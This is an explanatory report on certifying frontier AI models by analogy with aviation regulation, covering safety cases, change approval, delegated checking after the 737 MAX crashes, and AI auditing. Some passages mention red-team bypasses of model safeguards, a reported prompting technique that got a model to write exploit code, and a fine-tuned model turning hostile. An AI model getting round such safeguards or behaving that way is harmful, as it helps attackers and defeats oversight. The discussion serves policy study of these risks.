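Another approach is to require the developer to write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The regulator does not have to list every requirement in advance, because it can judge whether the argument holds. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

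Suppose the developer of Kestrel, the invented model in the certification example, claims that selling it through an app will not materially help a beginner make a biological weapon. It could argue that Kestrel lacks the necessary knowledge or that its safeguards keep the knowledge from beginners. If it chooses the second argument, it has to support several smaller claims:

- the screening programs stop nearly all dangerous requests, based on attacks by people the company paid to get past them;
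- staff find and close new tricks before many people learn them, based on records of earlier cases;
- outsiders cannot steal the parameters and run Kestrel without the screens, based on a security audit.

A reader can then test each claim separately. If an outside researcher finds a trick that keeps working for three weeks, the second claim fails and the conclusion no longer follows. This is harder to see in a list of passed tests, because the list doesn't include the reasons those tests should be enough.

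Safety cases suit products that change quickly and differ from one another, since the developer can build a new argument for each and has to state its assumptions. But the author of a safety case usually wants a particular answer. In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved had assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe.

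OpenAI announced in November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that it had introduced safety cases. It now also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. The value of the new system will depend on whether reviewers can reject a safety case when a competitor is about to release a better model. Safety cases are also subject to the sampling problem. However careful the argument, evidence from three million ordinary conversations would not cover attacks that nobody tried.

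### Machine learning inside aviation

Aviation regulators face a smaller version of the same problem, because manufacturers want to put machine learning into aircraft. The FAA published its first plan for this, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, in the summer of 2024, more than four years after EASA's first. According to the roadmap, the usual methods assume that a designer can explain every aspect of a system. A machine-learning system learns its task from data, so developers cannot connect each requirement to the lines of code that carry it out. This makes the level-by-level control of software development much less effective.

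The FAA's AI safety roadmap distinguishes between "learned AI" and "learning AI". Engineers fix a learned system's parameters after training and test the exact version that will fly. A learning system keeps adapting in service, so the aircraft may later fly with a version nobody tested. *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports the agency's warning that such a system might "adapt in a manner that degrades performance". The FAA wants separate methods for the two types.

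A frontier model with fixed parameters would count as learned AI, but its developer may replace it with a retrained version within weeks. Retraining raises new certification questions even for the much smaller models used in aviation.

The FAA plans to start with low-risk uses and gain experience before allowing riskier ones. It also insists that AI is a tool. An AI system may do an autopilot's work but cannot be a copilot, and the designer remains responsible for what the system does. Some requirements are easy to write even for a learned system. For example, a company that sells a device to monitor pilots' health must show that the device works equally well across ethnic groups.

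Europe is further ahead with detailed rules. In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. It planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply them to particular parts of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace, and in June 2026 it published a new draft of its technical guidance. EASA (2026) sorts systems by how much they leave to people:

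| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps people analyse information or decide |
| 2 | Acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

The company must give more evidence as the risk and the reliance on the system increase. If people fully and independently check a tool's output, the tool may need no approval of its own. For other systems, the company has to show that the training data were representative and that the system works reliably within its "declared operational domain", the conditions it is meant for. This is a sensible way to handle something nobody fully understands, but it depends on the task being narrow. Engineers can describe and sample the operational domain of a system that recognises runways in daylight. To define a domain like that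 for a general-purpose chatbot, the developer would have to exclude most of the uses its customers pay for.

Regulators have approved very little AI for aircraft so far. The FAA's main example in safety equipment is ACAS X, the newest standard for equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Engineers wrote the older version's rules around particular scenarios, but they used machine learning to develop the risk models for ACAS X. The learning takes place on the ground, and the aircraft carries a fixed result that engineers can examine. Military & Aerospace Electronics describes certification of AI for flight-critical roles as still to come, and expects manufacturers to begin with narrow uses that they can verify thoroughly.

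This caution dates back to at least 2020, when Will Hunt, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*. He studied aviation to see whether competition was pushing companies to cut corners on AI safety. He found little sign of it, and concluded that the industry was adopting AI slowly in systems where a failure could kill. Strict approval requirements probably explain some of this, though airlines and manufacturers also want to avoid the costs of a crash. Aviation's experience shows that regulators can hold back machine learning until the evidence improves, but not yet that they can certify a powerful model.

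The FAA has moved much faster with ground systems. On 21 September 2026, it began using Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) around Washington's three main airports. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion and recommend schedule changes. FAA specialists pass the recommendations to a national command centre, which sends them to local facilities. Managers there decide whether to follow them, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

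On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend SMART until the agency had answered questions about safety evaluations, training and oversight. Four days later, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the tool. They worried that it might interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information", according to Johnsson (2026) in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool*. On 10 November, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 centres that manage high-altitude traffic. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that the announcement came 50 days into a planned 90-day evaluation and did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

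The FAA did report that SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. Those figures measure efficiency, not safety. Even if all 180 changes were safe, the 3/p rule would let us conclude only that unsafe ones are rarer than about one in 60. It would be unfair to hold SMART to the billion-hour standard, because it does not steer aircraft and human checks limit the effect of a bad recommendation. But EASA warns that people may trust such systems too much, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". An evaluation could have measured how often local managers caught SMART's mistakes, which is the evidence the FAA most needs if it relies on those managers as the safeguard.

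## Whether approval can keep pace with new models

Even a regulator with good requirements and tests needs time to apply them. Aircraft manufacturers usually wait years for approval, while frontier developers replace their models within months. If an AI regulator took as long as the FAA, most models would be obsolete before it reached a decision. Supporters of approval have to explain how a review could be much faster and still be useful.

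### How long aircraft take

The FAA says certifying a new type of aircraft typically takes five to nine years. A derivative, which alters a design the agency has already approved, needs only an amended type certificate, which typically takes three to five years. Some recent projects have taken much longer.

| Aircraft | Application | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787, a new design | March 2003 | Approved in August 2011, after more than eight years |
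| Boeing 737 MAX, a derivative | January 2012 | Approved in March 2017, after about five years |
| Boeing 777-9, a derivative | December 2013 | Not approved after almost 13 years |
| Joby's electric air taxi, a new design | 2018 | Not approved after about eight years |
| Archer's electric air taxi, a new design | 2020 | Not approved after more than six years |

The 777-9 date comes from the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2019). An earlier Federal Register notice (2018) gives May 2015, which would still make the project eleven and a half years old. According to Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026), the test fleet had flown more than 4,800 hours by July 2026, and half of the planned certification testing was complete. Boeing expected to deliver the first aircraft in 2027.

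Smaller changes can also take years to approve. The 737 MAX 7, a shorter version of the MAX, first flew in March 2018, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026). The FAA approved it on 3 August 2026, after what it called "almost a decade of extensive review" (FAA, 2026).

Joby and Archer are developing small electric aircraft that take off vertically and then cruise on wings. In November, *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* (Ryan, 2026) reported that both companies had postponed their first American passenger flights to 2027. Archer's pilots had not yet taken its aircraft from vertical to winged flight. In March, Joby had expected FAA pilots to begin their test flights later that year (Joby Aviation, *Joby's First FAA-Conforming Aircraft Takes Flight*, 2026). By November, it expected to spend the first half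 of 2027 training those pilots and doing more flights of its own before the FAA's tests could start.

### What takes the time

Writing the requirements for an unusual design can take years. The 777-9 has a 235-foot wing, too wide for the airport gates that earlier 777s use, so its wingtips fold up on the ground. No existing rule covered folding wingtips, and an aircraft that took off with them folded could crash. The FAA proposed special conditions in November 2017, answered comments from four parties and issued the final version in May 2018. Boeing had to provide more than one independent warning, a way to prevent take-off with an unsecured wingtip, and a mechanism that could withstand 65-knot gusts. The public part of this process took more than six months for one feature.

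Air taxis are so unusual that the FAA has no standard set of rules for them, so it combines parts of the rules for aeroplanes and helicopters with new ones. It issued the final requirements for Joby's air taxi in March 2024, more than five years after the company applied. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at Holland & Knight, identifies negotiating these requirements as the lengthy part of certification. The FAA and the company settle each question in a document called an issue paper, which may go back and forth repeatedly while the company supplies more data.

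The company must then build aircraft that match the design it submitted, and fly them. Boeing made 972 test flights with the 737-10, the longest MAX. The last, in July 2026, checked that the crew could hear the lavatory smoke alarm and the cabin speakers. Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) reported that the system safety assessments, which analyse how systems could fail and what would follow, were then only 32% complete. The FAA approved the aircraft in October (Holloway, 2026, *FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, clearing way for deliveries*).

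Staffing also limits the pace of approval. The FAA's certification service has more than 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists, who oversee nearly all American civil aircraft, engines and propellers, including those already in service.

But the regulator causes only part of the delay. Flying's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process* attributes the 777X's troubles to problems with its design and part quality, and to a 2020 test flight in which the aircraft pitched without a command. Boeing also had to redesign the MAX's engine anti-ice system, which could overheat and weaken the structure around the engine inlet. Total certification times therefore overstate how long a review would take if the product were ready.

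### Congress and the air taxis

Members of both parties in Congress think the FAA is too slow with air taxis. In February 2026, six senators introduced the Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act, which would give the FAA 180 days to publish a plan for improving issue papers. The plan would include stable policies on recurring questions, so each company does not have to negotiate them afresh. Within 270 days, the agency would also have to publish expected time ranges for the main steps of certification, including its own replies. It would have to separate routine findings from safety-critical ones in its guidance on delegation.

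A Senate committee passed an amended version in July, with three recorded votes against. The amendments made the time ranges explicitly "non-binding", and the FAA could leave complex issues out of them. Even senators who wanted faster approvals were unwilling to force the agency to decide by a fixed date. By early August, according to Inman and colleagues, the House committee had not acted on its own version.

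The FAA plans to speed up airliner certification by updating its standards so that manufacturers need fewer special conditions and exemptions, which would shorten the negotiations over each design. The agency promised to maintain or increase safety but, when it announced the plan, did not say which conditions it would drop.

### Twelve models in one review

Frontier developers work to a different schedule. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. The pace did not slow in 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November.

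The two Fable models came five months apart. At that pace, if Anthropic had applied for approval of Fable 5 in June 2026 and the review had taken five years, it would have had twelve newer models to sell by the time it received an answer in June 2031. A nine-year review would span almost 22 such gaps, and even a six-month review would end after the next model was ready.

Regulators can review several models at once, so a long review would not necessarily reduce the number of releases, but it would delay each one and increase the regulator's workload. Suppose six developers each submit a model every five months. If reviews took five years, the regulator would eventually have 72 models under review at once, compared with usually one or two if reviews took a month. A small agency could therefore keep up if each review needed little enough work to finish in a month.

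The twelve-to-one comparison is somewhat unfair to aviation, because Fable 5.2 may be closer to a new version of the 777 than to an entirely new aircraft. A developer's version numbers do not show how much a model has changed. Aviation has rules for judging how much an aircraft has changed, and they let a manufacturer improve an approved aircraft without starting the approval process again.

### How aviation approves changes

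Under the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. The FAA can approve minor changes by an agreed method before it sees any supporting data. For a major change, the company must supply the data and show that the change and the areas it affects meet the requirements.

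A manufacturer that wants to add a derivative applies to amend its type certificate. Another company that wants to modify the aircraft, for example by turning an old airliner into a freighter, applies for a supplemental type certificate, which covers the modification and its effects on the original design.

Under the changed-product rule, a change and everything it affects must normally meet the rules in force on the day the company applies. The company may use older rules for parts the change does not affect, for changes the FAA finds are not significant, and where the newer rules would add little safety or be impractical.

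Some changes are automatically significant, including those that alter the aircraft's general configuration or invalidate the assumptions behind the original approval. The FAA also considers each change together with relevant earlier ones, so a company cannot avoid the newer rules by dividing a large redesign into small steps. According to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013), it introduced the rule because small changes had accumulated until aircraft differed significantly from the original product. The rule requires a company to evaluate the change and its effects, but not to certify the whole aircraft again.

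Special conditions also save work on later models. The folding-wingtip conditions apply to any future version of the 777 with the same feature. Similarly, an AI regulator could write a special condition for Kestrel's web browsing that also covered Kestrel's successors, so the first review would take the longest.

### What would count as a minor change to a model

Aviation's approval system works because engineers can usually tell which parts of an aircraft a change affects. A new galley oven adds weight and uses electricity but does not alter the rudder. Retraining a model adjusts parameters it uses for many tasks, so nobody can tell in advance which parts will stay the same.

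In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues retrained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. About a fifth of its replies to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming were then harmful or hostile. A reviewer who had checked only its programming would have missed this change.

A regulator could instead define a minor change by its test results. After retraining, the developer would repeat all the automated tests from the original approval, and the change would count as minor if the scores stayed within agreed margins. This is much more practical for a model than for an aircraft. Boeing flew the 737-10 for about 2,060 hours, whereas a developer can rerun millions of short automated tests within hours. The regulator could reserve slower tests, such as attacks by human experts, for models whose scores had changed.

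A test finds only the kinds of failure it covers. An aircraft engineer can explain why an oven will not affect the rudder, but an AI developer would know only that the tests had detected no difference. The regulator would therefore need to add tests regularly and repeat some expert attacks even when the scores were stable.

Aviation's rule about assumptions is easier to apply to AI. Suppose the regulator approved Kestrel on the assumption that a person would review its work every hour. If the company then let Kestrel run a customer's computer systems unsupervised for a week, the change would be significant even if the parameters stayed the same. Moving the same parameters to faster chips could be a minor change if tests confirmed that the answers had not changed.

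Small improvements can also add up. If each of twelve versions solved 5% more hacking problems than the one before, no single step would look large, but the twelfth would solve about 80% more than the original. A regulator would need to compare each version with the last one it had fully reviewed, as well as with the one just before it.

### Reviewing earlier, or reviewing the developer

A regulator could save time by starting its review before a model is finished, as *Certified Safe* proposes with its checkpoints during training. By the end of training, the regulator would already know the model's design, expected abilities and planned tests.

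Starting the review early would help, but the FAA already works alongside manufacturers from the planning stage, and certification still takes years. An early start saves little time if the two sides are still arguing about the requirements. Developers also do much of the work on refusals and honesty near the end of training, so tests on a half-trained model reveal less about how the finished one will behave, and the regulator would still have to test the final version.

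Another approach is to approve the developer's methods and let it release models that stay within agreed limits. The FAA does this on a small scale when it accepts a company's method for handling minor changes. American regulators also let makers of medical devices that use machine learning submit a plan for future changes. Once the regulators approve the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

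For a frontier developer, the approval might cover any model that stayed below set scores on hacking and biological tests and kept the same safeguards. A model outside those limits would need its own review. The regulator's workload would then depend mainly on how often models crossed a limit, and much less on how often companies released new models.

A company with approved methods can still make a dangerous product. Boeing had the FAA's permission to manufacture when it delivered the 737 MAX 9 that lost its door plug. AI developers also change their training methods often, so approval of last year's methods may be poor evidence that this year's models are safe. Approving methods therefore works best for modest updates, combined with unannounced checks on some of the resulting models.

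### A fixed deadline

A government could also limit the length of its review. The June 2026 executive order provides for up to 30 days of vetting before release, about a fifth of the gap between the two Fable models. Developers could plan around a delay of that length, and many would spend the time preparing the launch anyway.

Thirty days allows a great deal of automated testing. Ten thousand copies of a model could complete 432 million one-minute conversations, or 900,000 eight-hour jobs. By the 3/p rule, 900,000 jobs without a failure would support a claim of fewer than one failure in 300,000 on similar jobs. But extra computers do not speed up every test. A laboratory trial with 400 beginners, or a serious attempt by a few experts to invent new attacks, may take longer than a month. A company could do this work before the thirty days begin if the regulator had told it which tests to do.

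The law must also settle what happens if the regulator has not decided by the deadline. Under the American drug law of 1938, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the regulator objected or extended the period. In 1960, a manufacturer applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the reviewing official, repeatedly found the evidence incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. By late 1961, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Congress ended automatic approval the next year.

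An AI law with a 30-day limit would need a similar way to pause the deadline when evidence was missing. Regulators could use that power to delay a model indefinitely, so developers would want a right of appeal. If models could go on sale automatically once the deadline passed, an overloaded agency would let through models it had not examined. If models were refused automatically, staff shortages would keep them off the market. Either rule would be safer if the agency had enough staff to meet the deadline.

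### Slower release as a benefit

Some people see delay as a reason to require approval, because it would give society time to prepare for each new ability. For example, before attackers get an equally capable model, software owners need time to fix flaws like those Claude Mythos Preview found. Downer's account of design stability also somewhat supports delay, because frontier developers usually replace a model before they can learn from long service.

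A long approval can also improve aircraft already in service, as with the 737 MAX 7 and 10. Boeing will fit existing MAX aircraft with the redesigned engine anti-ice system and an improved system for preventing false cockpit warnings.

Delaying a new airliner mainly loses airlines money and fuel savings, because they keep flying older types with good safety records. Delaying a new AI model leaves people using an older one that may make more mistakes or be easier to misuse. Security fixes would need a faster approval route, much as the FAA can order an urgent fix to an aircraft within days. Delaying public release also does not stop a developer from using the model internally to build the next one. Slowing progress in AI abilities would therefore require rules on development as well, such as the limits on capability growth in the SAFE AI Act.

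Staged release would make better use of the time approval takes. Under a White House programme, air taxi companies can begin limited operations before they have a type certificate. Bloomberg Government's *Joby Aviation Selected For White House Air Taxi Program* (2026) lists ten states where Joby may take part. Joby has made demonstration flights in Texas and Florida, but it cannot carry paying passengers until the FAA has done substantial flight testing. Archer currently has separate permission to fly piloted demonstrations from a runway in Los Angeles, but not to take off vertically.

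An AI regulator could likewise let a developer offer a new model to a few hundred vetted customers while the review continued, then allow wider use as the evidence improved. Their use would reveal ordinary mistakes that the developer's tests had missed, but it would show much less about deliberate misuse, because the vetting would exclude the people most likely to attempt it.

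## Who does the checking, and who can refuse

Reviewing a frontier model within a month would take highly skilled people, and most of them work for the companies that build the models. Aviation has a similar shortage, so the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. The 737 MAX crashes exposed the weakness of that arrangement. AI developers already test their own models, so lawmakers have to decide who else should check them and who may refuse a release. In the United States, the officials who have used the power to refuse so far are not the ones who run the tests.

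### Why manufacturers' staff check their own aircraft

American law has let the aviation regulator delegate checks to private individuals since 1950, and the FAA could not easily do all the checks itself. In March 2019, its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. The agency's whole certification service now has more than 1,300 employees.

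The manufacturer's staff also know more about its aircraft than the FAA does. An engineer who has worked on one company's flight controls for 20 years understands them better than an official who covers many systems. The engineer sees the design change from week to week, while the FAA sees mainly what the company sends it. The FAA struggles to hire such engineers because industry pays more.

The FAA tries to keep novel and dangerous questions for itself and to delegate routine ones, such as whether a new seat fabric passes the standard fire test, to the manufacturers' own employees. These employees apply the FAA's published standards, and the agency can take any task back, but the company pays them. The FAA once appointed individual engineers at each manufacturer, who dealt directly with FAA specialists. Under a system the agency created in 2005, the company selects and manages them. By 2018,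 Boeing had about 1,500 employees in this role, and the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen staff.

### How the 737 MAX passed

In 2011, Boeing decided to fit new engines to the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, instead of developing a new aircraft. This made the MAX a derivative of the older design. Boeing also wanted existing 737 pilots to be able to fly it without simulator training. In an investigation published in September 2020, the House transportation committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount on each aircraft if the pilots needed that training.

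The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. At first, MCAS could act only in rare high-speed turns. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail about four times as far, and removed the requirement for a second kind of reading before it could act. A single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, could then set it off. If the sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again seconds after the pilots corrected it.

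Boeing classed a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic, and that rating allowed the design to depend on one sensor. The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. House investigators found that Boeing had not told the FAA about this result. Downer points out that which parts count as safety-critical is also a matter of interpretation. For MCAS, the people with the most relevant evidence had a commercial reason to choose the milder rating.

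Information also failed to reach some of the people who needed it inside the FAA. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the 2016 change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. The FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a January 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training officials. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

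On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia after a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, killing 189 people. The FAA sent airlines instructions for handling the fault but let the aircraft keep flying. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the EU on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. The FAA kept it grounded for 20 months.

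*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that Boeing ended up certifying 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. The inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. In an internal Boeing survey cited in the paper, 39% of the employees doing this work perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported it.

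Delegation was only part of the problem. FAA officials themselves approved the shortened manual, and they left the aircraft in service after an analysis predicted more crashes. An independent checker who found the flaw would still have needed someone at the agency willing to act on it.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command, and about changes to those systems. The FAA approves each company employee who acts on its behalf, and those employees may speak to it directly. Managers who put improper pressure on them face fines. The law keeps delegation in place but limits what the FAA can delegate on critical design features, and it makes it harder for a company to control what information reaches the FAA.

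### Missing bolts

The law concentrated on design, but the next serious failure was in manufacturing. In January 2024, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 over Oregon. The plug is a panel that fills an opening some airlines use for an extra exit. The NTSB concluded in June 2025 that Boeing workers had opened it to repair damaged rivets and had not put back the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had recorded the removal, so no inspector knew to check. The plug shifted gradually upwards over 154 flights before it came off. Nobody died, partly because the seats beside it were empty.

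The NTSB blamed Boeing for not training, guiding and supervising its staff well enough for them to follow its procedure for removing parts. It also blamed the FAA, whose inspections and audits had failed to make Boeing correct repeated breaches of that procedure. Type certification could not have prevented the failure, because the approved design included the missing bolts.

After the 2019 grounding, the FAA stopped Boeing's staff from issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX jets. It later capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month and sent more inspectors to the factories, and in September 2025 it began letting Boeing's staff issue some certificates again. A regulator that can restrict a company by degrees like this can press it for better work without closing it down.

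The two failures call for different kinds of checking. An outsider would have needed Boeing's internal test records and its engineers' trust to catch the MCAS problem. Catching the missing bolts would have required an inspector to watch how work was actually done in the factory. An AI auditor who only tested finished models could miss both kinds of problem.

### Who could check an AI model

AI developers' employees do not act on a regulator's behalf. They mostly test models against their companies' own policies, and the companies negotiate terms with any outsiders they bring in. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information.

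One remedy is a government evaluator. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and began with up to $10 million from Congress in 2024. Both institutes test models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Neither institute has the power to demand a model or block a release.

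In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a stronger role for CAISI in a blueprint for a federal law. Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not stop a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that this turns a mandatory review into something closer to advice. A developer that ignored a warning would have to publish CAISI's findings and might face lawsuits later. Khan considers that workable for most harms but weak for catastrophes, which a lawsuit cannot undo.

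Her broader objection is that most of what the blueprint relies on does not exist yet. There are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development, and very few people are qualified to audit a frontier developer. Congress could override state laws in a single vote, but developing the methods and training the auditors would take years, so states could lose rules that already work before the federal replacement is ready.

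Khan also questions why the checkers should be private. Governments usually certify outside assessors when there is too much work for officials, but there are only about five frontier developers. Even if six developers released models at the pace of the two Fable models, a regulator would have only about 14 reviews a year. If each review took twenty people a month, the regulator would need 24 full-time staff. The workload would grow if the regulator also reviewed updates and models that companies use only internally, but it would probably stay far below the FAA's.

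Finding those people would be harder than paying for their computers. Khan notes that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, enough to pay 200 people $500,000 each if CAISI spent it on nothing else. Most candidates would come from the developers and might expect to return to them. She recommends conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period before people move between CAISI and the developers. She also wants CAISI to have the final say over its own tests, because whoever writes the benchmark largely decides what counts as dangerous.

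The second option is a regulatory market, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023. The government would set a required result, such as a maximum rate at which a model helps testers carry out a particular kind of cyberattack. It would license private firms to achieve that result, and every developer would have to hire one. The firms could choose their own methods and compete to find better or cheaper ones. The government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

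This would let the checkers pay industry salaries and change their methods without waiting for new rules. It also has precedents, such as the testing organisation UL, whose safety mark goes on some 22 billion products a year. Brundage and colleagues point out that UL grew because manufacturers, retailers and regulators all wanted its judgement. But UL can afford to lose a customer who dislikes a result. With five developers of similar size, an auditor that refused to approve one of them might lose a fifth of its possible income. The government would also have trouble spotting a lax auditor if the harm was rare, because a careless auditor and a careful one could both go ten years without a catastrophe. Random assignment, which Anthropic's framework suggests for high-stakes cases, would reduce the first problem but not the second.

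The third option relies mainly on developers' own tests and lets outsiders review them. This is cheap and quick because the developer already has the tools and staff. It is also the closest to the FAA's delegation, so it has the same weakness. A reviewer of Boeing's safety analysis could have questioned the four-second assumption, but without access to internal records would not have known about the pilot who took more than ten.

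The three can work together. A government body could test the most dangerous abilities itself, where it has classified knowledge, and supervise private auditors who examine the rest of the company.

### What the auditors conclude from aviation

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public oversight. They draw two main lessons from the 737 MAX. The first is that a company should not certify itself under commercial pressure, so auditors must be independent. The second is that regulators who do not understand a technology become "rubber stamps" for the companies they oversee. Brundage and colleagues conclude that private firms should do most of the auditing, because governments cannot match private salaries.

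The first lesson follows directly from the Boeing case, but the case gives weaker support for private auditors. Boeing's checkers had technical expertise but lacked independence from the company that paid them, and an auditor paid by the developer has a milder form of the same problem. The paper recognises this and calls for other ways of paying auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for accounting firms in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from a market for private audits.

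The paper also proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole, including its security and the models it uses internally. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second, as a near-term goal, for the leading developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Even the second would give auditors a better chance of finding something like the simulator test, if staff felt able to talk to them.

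If a certificate named a level, the public would also know how much checking was behind it. 737 MAX passengers could not tell from the word "certified" how much of the checking Boeing had done itself. The paper also proposes that audit findings expire when their assumptions stop being true, which suits a product that changes within weeks.

### The order of 2 June and the letter of 12 June

CAISI's agreements with developers already let the American government test some frontier models before release. President Trump set out a new review process by executive order, without Congress. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, issued on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are "covered". Developers may give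 the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

The order describes all of this as voluntary, and its section on frontier models states that it gives no authority to create mandatory licensing. Under another clause, outsiders gain no rights they could enforce in court. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a licence without a statute authorising it.

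Ten days later, the Commerce Department used an existing statute to restrict access to two versions of an Anthropic model, both released on 9 June. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either. He threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

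Lutnick relied on export-control law, which lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Applying one to every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. Lutnick did not formally contradict the executive order, since he acted under a different law.

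Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to Amazon researchers who had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that older and weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same. It also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

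Anthropic had an obvious interest in this version of events, and the government has not published its own. It is therefore unclear whether officials overreacted to a minor weakness or knew of something worse. Before the launch, the US government, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. They had no agreed scale for judging how serious a bypass was, so even if they had agreed on a finding, officials would not have known from it when to act. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

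On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, including what evidence he had, whether rival models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, and what would restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). On 26 June, the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests than before.

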